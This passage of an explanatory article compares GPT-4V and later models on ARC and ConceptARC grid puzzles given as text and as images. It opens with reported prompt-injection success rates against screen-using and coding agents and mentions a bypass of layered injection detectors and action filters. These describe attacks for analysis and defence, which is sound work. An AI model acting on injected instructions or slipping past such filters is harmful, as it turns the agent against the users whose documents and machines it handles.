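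These figures are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, who tested older models and tailored each attack to its target. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Even when the failure rate is low, failures can add up over many attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so about one in 480 succeeded.

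Agents that work from screenshots are the closest successors to GPT-4V in these tests, and they remain especially vulnerable. Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 0.3% for coding. This may be because a screenshot combines the user's own documents with web pages and advertisements, without marking who wrote what. Repeated attempts also help attackers. According to SuperAlign, which reproduced Anthropic's figures, attacks on a screen-using agent running an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

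Anthropic therefore also uses detectors in many of its products to scan incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Claude Code, its coding agent, adds a filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. Rehberger has since found an attack on this arrangement that, according to Willison, works 80% of the time. Willison thinks Anthropic is putting "a great deal of faith" in the arrangement.

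## Grid puzzles and the dispute over visual reasoning

Two documents from September 2023 give quite different impressions of how well GPT-4V understood pictures. In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Zhengyuan Yang and colleagues at Microsoft reported "impressive human-level capabilities" in many of the areas they tried, which ranged from car damage to IQ test questions. In the other, experts who tested the model for OpenAI found that it could take in detailed, highly specialised images from scientific papers, and that it sometimes assessed claims of new discoveries correctly. But it also sometimes merged labels, missed symbols in diagrams, and could not tell where things were in a picture or what the colours stood for.

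The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues wanted to record what GPT-4V might be able to do, even unreliably. They chose which examples to show, and warned that some complex ones might work only with specially designed prompts. They avoided benchmarks partly because GPT-4V's training data was not public and might have included the questions. For the same reason, they tried to use pictures that were not online or that dated from after April 2023. That makes memorised answers less likely, but hand-picked successes do not show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI published no rates for its testers' findings either.

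Measuring visual reasoning requires a fixed set of unfamiliar problems and human scores on the same problems. OpenAI's launch scores came from tests on photos, documents and charts, where general knowledge can help a model. General knowledge helps much less with puzzles made of coloured grids.

### How the puzzles work

The AI researcher François Chollet published the best-known set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to four pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet left out language and other learned symbols, so the puzzles need only basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes.

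The following puzzle, invented as an illustration, is much simpler than most of Chollet's. The table shows it as a picture and as rows of numbers, in which 0 means black, 1 blue, 2 red and 3 green.

| | Input (picture) | Output (picture) | Input (numbers) | Output (numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | ⬛🟥⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 |
| | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛🟥⬛ | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 |
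| Example 2 | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| | 🟦⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| | ⬛⬛⬛ | 🟦⬛⬛ | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Test | ⬛⬛🟩 | ? | 0 0 3 | ? |
| | ⬛⬛⬛ | ? | 0 0 0 | ? |
| | ⬛⬛⬛ | ? | 0 0 0 | ? |

The coloured square falls to the bottom of its column, so the answer has a green square in the bottom right corner. The picture and the numbers contain the same information. Most people would find the picture easier, but a language model that receives the numbers already has every cell in order. A model that receives the picture must first work out how many cells there are and what colour each one is. Real ARC grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

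Many ARC puzzles are hard even for people, so in 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell released an easier set called ConceptARC. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver who understands a concept should be able to solve most of its 30 puzzles. People solved 91% of the 480 puzzles, while GPT-4, given the puzzles as text, solved at most 25%.

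### The 2023 experiment

That comparison had two weaknesses. The prompt for GPT-4 was very simple and might not have explained the task well enough. GPT-4 had also received the puzzles as numbers, while people had seen pictures, and some researchers argued that only a model with image input could be fairly compared with people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) addressed both problems.

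Text-only GPT-4 first received detailed instructions and a solved example, and it had three guesses per puzzle, as the human participants did. Its score on the full set rose to 33%, still far below the humans' 91%. It did best on puzzles about the top and bottom of flat figures, at about 60%, and worst on those that required it to extract an object from the grid, at 13%.

Running all 480 puzzles with images would have cost too much, so they tested GPT-4V on 48 very simple ones, three per concept. Moskvichev and colleagues had used these simple puzzles to check that human participants were paying attention, and only 12 of 482 people failed two or more of the three they received.

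| Solver | Format | Share of the 48 puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | Images | 95% |
| GPT-4 | Text | 69% |
| GPT-4V, no solved example | Images | 25% |
| GPT-4V, one solved example | Images | 23% |

GPT-4V did much worse on grid puzzles shown as pictures than GPT-4 did on them written as numbers. A program that won a 2020 ARC contest by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations solved 81% of the same puzzles.

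GPT-4V scored low even though Mitchell and colleagues had adapted the test to help it. They first put a whole puzzle into one image, then one pair of grids per image, but the model gave no correct answers until they put each grid in its own image. Because it could not reliably convert a grid into text, either as colour names or as numbers, they asked it only to describe the answer in words and state its dimensions. They graded the description regardless of whether the model gave the right rule. Several wrong answers included details copied from the solved example in the prompt, so they also ran the test without that example.

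A gap of 44 points is far too large to be chance, even with only 48 puzzles, each worth about two percentage points. GPT-4V's results were less steady than its two similar scores make them look. It solved 12 puzzles without the example and 11 with it, but only seven both times.

The text and image tests differed in more than the format of the input, however. Text-only GPT-4 had to write out every cell, while GPT-4V only had to describe the grid, which is probably easier but leaves more to the grader's judgment. The researchers ran the image version without an example in ChatGPT, where the model could comment on each pair before it saw the test grid, and ran the version with an example through the API. The text scores came from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while the API's image model was the newer GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo was meant to be more capable, so the change of model probably does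 not explain the drop.

### Weak reasoning or weak sight?

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that neither version of GPT-4 could form abstractions as robustly as people do. The text results alone support this, since GPT-4 received every cell accurately as input and still failed two-thirds of the full set.

The further drop with images is more likely due to errors in reading the grids. Text-only GPT-4 solved more than two-thirds of the simple puzzles, so a similar model could work out most of their rules. GPT-4V also could not reliably copy a grid into text, which requires no reasoning about rules. It read printed English in images well, but the grids required it to locate and count plain coloured cells. If it misread the cells, it was trying to infer the rule from incorrect data.

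The 2023 scores cannot settle the dispute because they do not show how often GPT-4V found the right rule but described the wrong grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell and Moskvichev, collected that information for newer models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They asked each model for the rule and the finished grid on all 480 ConceptARC puzzles, then judged the rules by hand. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which reason at length before they answer. In some runs, the models could also write and execute Python programs. The table gives the share of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

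| Solver | Text | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

Both human scores come from the same participants, but this one is lower than the earlier study's 91% because Beger and colleagues counted only people's first guesses, to match the single guess they gave the models. On that basis, o3 did slightly better than people when it received the puzzles as numbers and far worse when it received them as pictures. These image scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4V's 25%, because GPT-4V had much easier puzzles and three guesses, and answered in words. Without Python, GPT-4o, which replaced GPT-4V, solved none of the 480 puzzles from images.

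The models seem much better at stating the rules of image puzzles than at getting the grids right. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The contrast is greatest for o3 without Python. Beger and colleagues' breakdown implies that it gave the intended rule for about 30% of the image puzzles, against about 55% of the text ones. Switching from text to images therefore reduced the number of intended rules o3 gave by less than half, but reduced its correct grids by more than nine-tenths.

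Their examination of the wrong answers also suggests that the difficulty lay in seeing the puzzles. Even with Python, o3 made visible perceptual errors on about half of the image puzzles, and Gemini on about three-quarters. The models got the grid size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colours. OpenAI's testers had reported similar trouble with positions and colours in 2023.

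When Beger and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from low to medium, its text score rose by almost nine points, but its image score fell slightly, from 6.7% to 5.6%. Access to Python did not improve the text score but greatly improved the image score, probably because a short program can measure a picture's cells and colours directly, so the model no longer has to judge them by sight.

Difficulty seeing the grids does not explain all of the models' errors. Even when given the puzzles as text, o3 solved only 47% of the "clean up" puzzles, in which the solver removes stray cells and reproduces the rest of the grid, compared with 89% for people. It did much better on counting puzzles, whose answers are often very small. These models seem to have difficulty producing large, complicated grids, whether they work from text or images.

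### Correct answers from the wrong rules

Text scores can also overstate a model's abstract reasoning. In the invented puzzle, a model could ignore falling squares and sort the numbers in each column from smallest to largest. This gives the right answer in both examples and in the test, but only by coincidence, because the colour numbers are arbitrary labels. If a green square (3) started above a red one (2), falling would leave green on top, while sorting would put it at the bottom.

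Beger and colleagues found real cases like this. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead ranked the objects by size, used the colour numbers to break ties, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. When o3 solved a text puzzle correctly with Python available, its stated rule was wrong or different from the intended one about 27% of the time, compared with about 7% for people.

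The comparison with people is rough. The researchers could not classify about a fifth of the human rules behind correct answers, and had no human rules for wrong answers. People also saw pictures, and might have tried similar shortcuts if given numbers. A different rule that fits every example is not a mistake in itself. But the puzzles are meant to test whether a solver can find the simple idea a person would see, and a score for finished grids does not show whether it did.

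In a small follow-up experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits used to write the puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged. On the public ARC puzzles, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles written with digits. The experiment shows that the score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of notation, but it does not prove their explanation, because unusual strings of symbols may also be harder for a model to process in general.

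### Treating the puzzles as pictures

These models do much worse with image input, but in 2026 Hu, Cy and colleagues argued in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* for treating the puzzles as images rather than numbers. Many of the rules involve reflection, symmetry or gravity, which people know from looking at the world, and a row of numbers hides the arrangement that makes these rules obvious.

Hu and colleagues built a small vision network and trained it without any text. It places each grid at a random size and position on a larger canvas, divides the canvas into small patches, and predicts the colour of every cell in the answer. It learned from 400 ARC training puzzles, plus extra examples of the same rules. For each new puzzle, it trains briefly on that puzzle's few examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. This takes about 70 seconds on one graphics chip.

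The network solved 54.5% of ARC's public evaluation puzzles with two guesses per puzzle. Several networks combined solved 60.4%, about the same as the reported human average of 60.2%. The same kind of network scored only 26.8% without the visual parts of the design, which were the two-dimensional position information, the patches and the changes in size and position.

These results show that a system can solve many ARC puzzles without language, so a picture is not an inherently worse format. They do not show that the network reads images better than GPT-4V did, because its canvas is built from the original grid data, with an exact colour code for every cell, and the network never has to find the cells in an ordinary image file. Hu and colleagues also trained it only for these puzzles, and it cannot answer a question about a photograph. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set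 (now called ARC-AGI-1), the combined networks scored only 11.1%.

### Puzzle scores in late 2026

General models have since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Smaller systems have also improved quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2026 contest solved 91.25% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

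GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly scored 95.8% on puzzles given as text. Beger and colleagues note that ARC Prize presents the puzzles as rows of numbers in its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 evaluations. The score is strong evidence that the model can find and apply unfamiliar rules, which GPT-4 did poorly in 2023 even on simple puzzles, but it is little evidence of how well the model would do if it were given pictures.

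ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That report covers a slightly earlier model, which scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The earlier model also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

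ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each ARC-AGI-3 game as logical rules in its own shorthand. This reasoning is impressive, but the model could have done it from either a picture of the screen or a list of the colours in its cells. It is less clear which of these the model received than it is for ARC-AGI-2, so the ARC-AGI-3 scores are better evidence about exploration, memory and planning than about sight.

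Beger and colleagues did not test models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra on images, so their results do not show how much of o3's difficulty with pictures remains in newer models. Giving Astra the same puzzles as numbers and as pictures, as they did with o3, would show whether its visual perception has improved as much as its reasoning.
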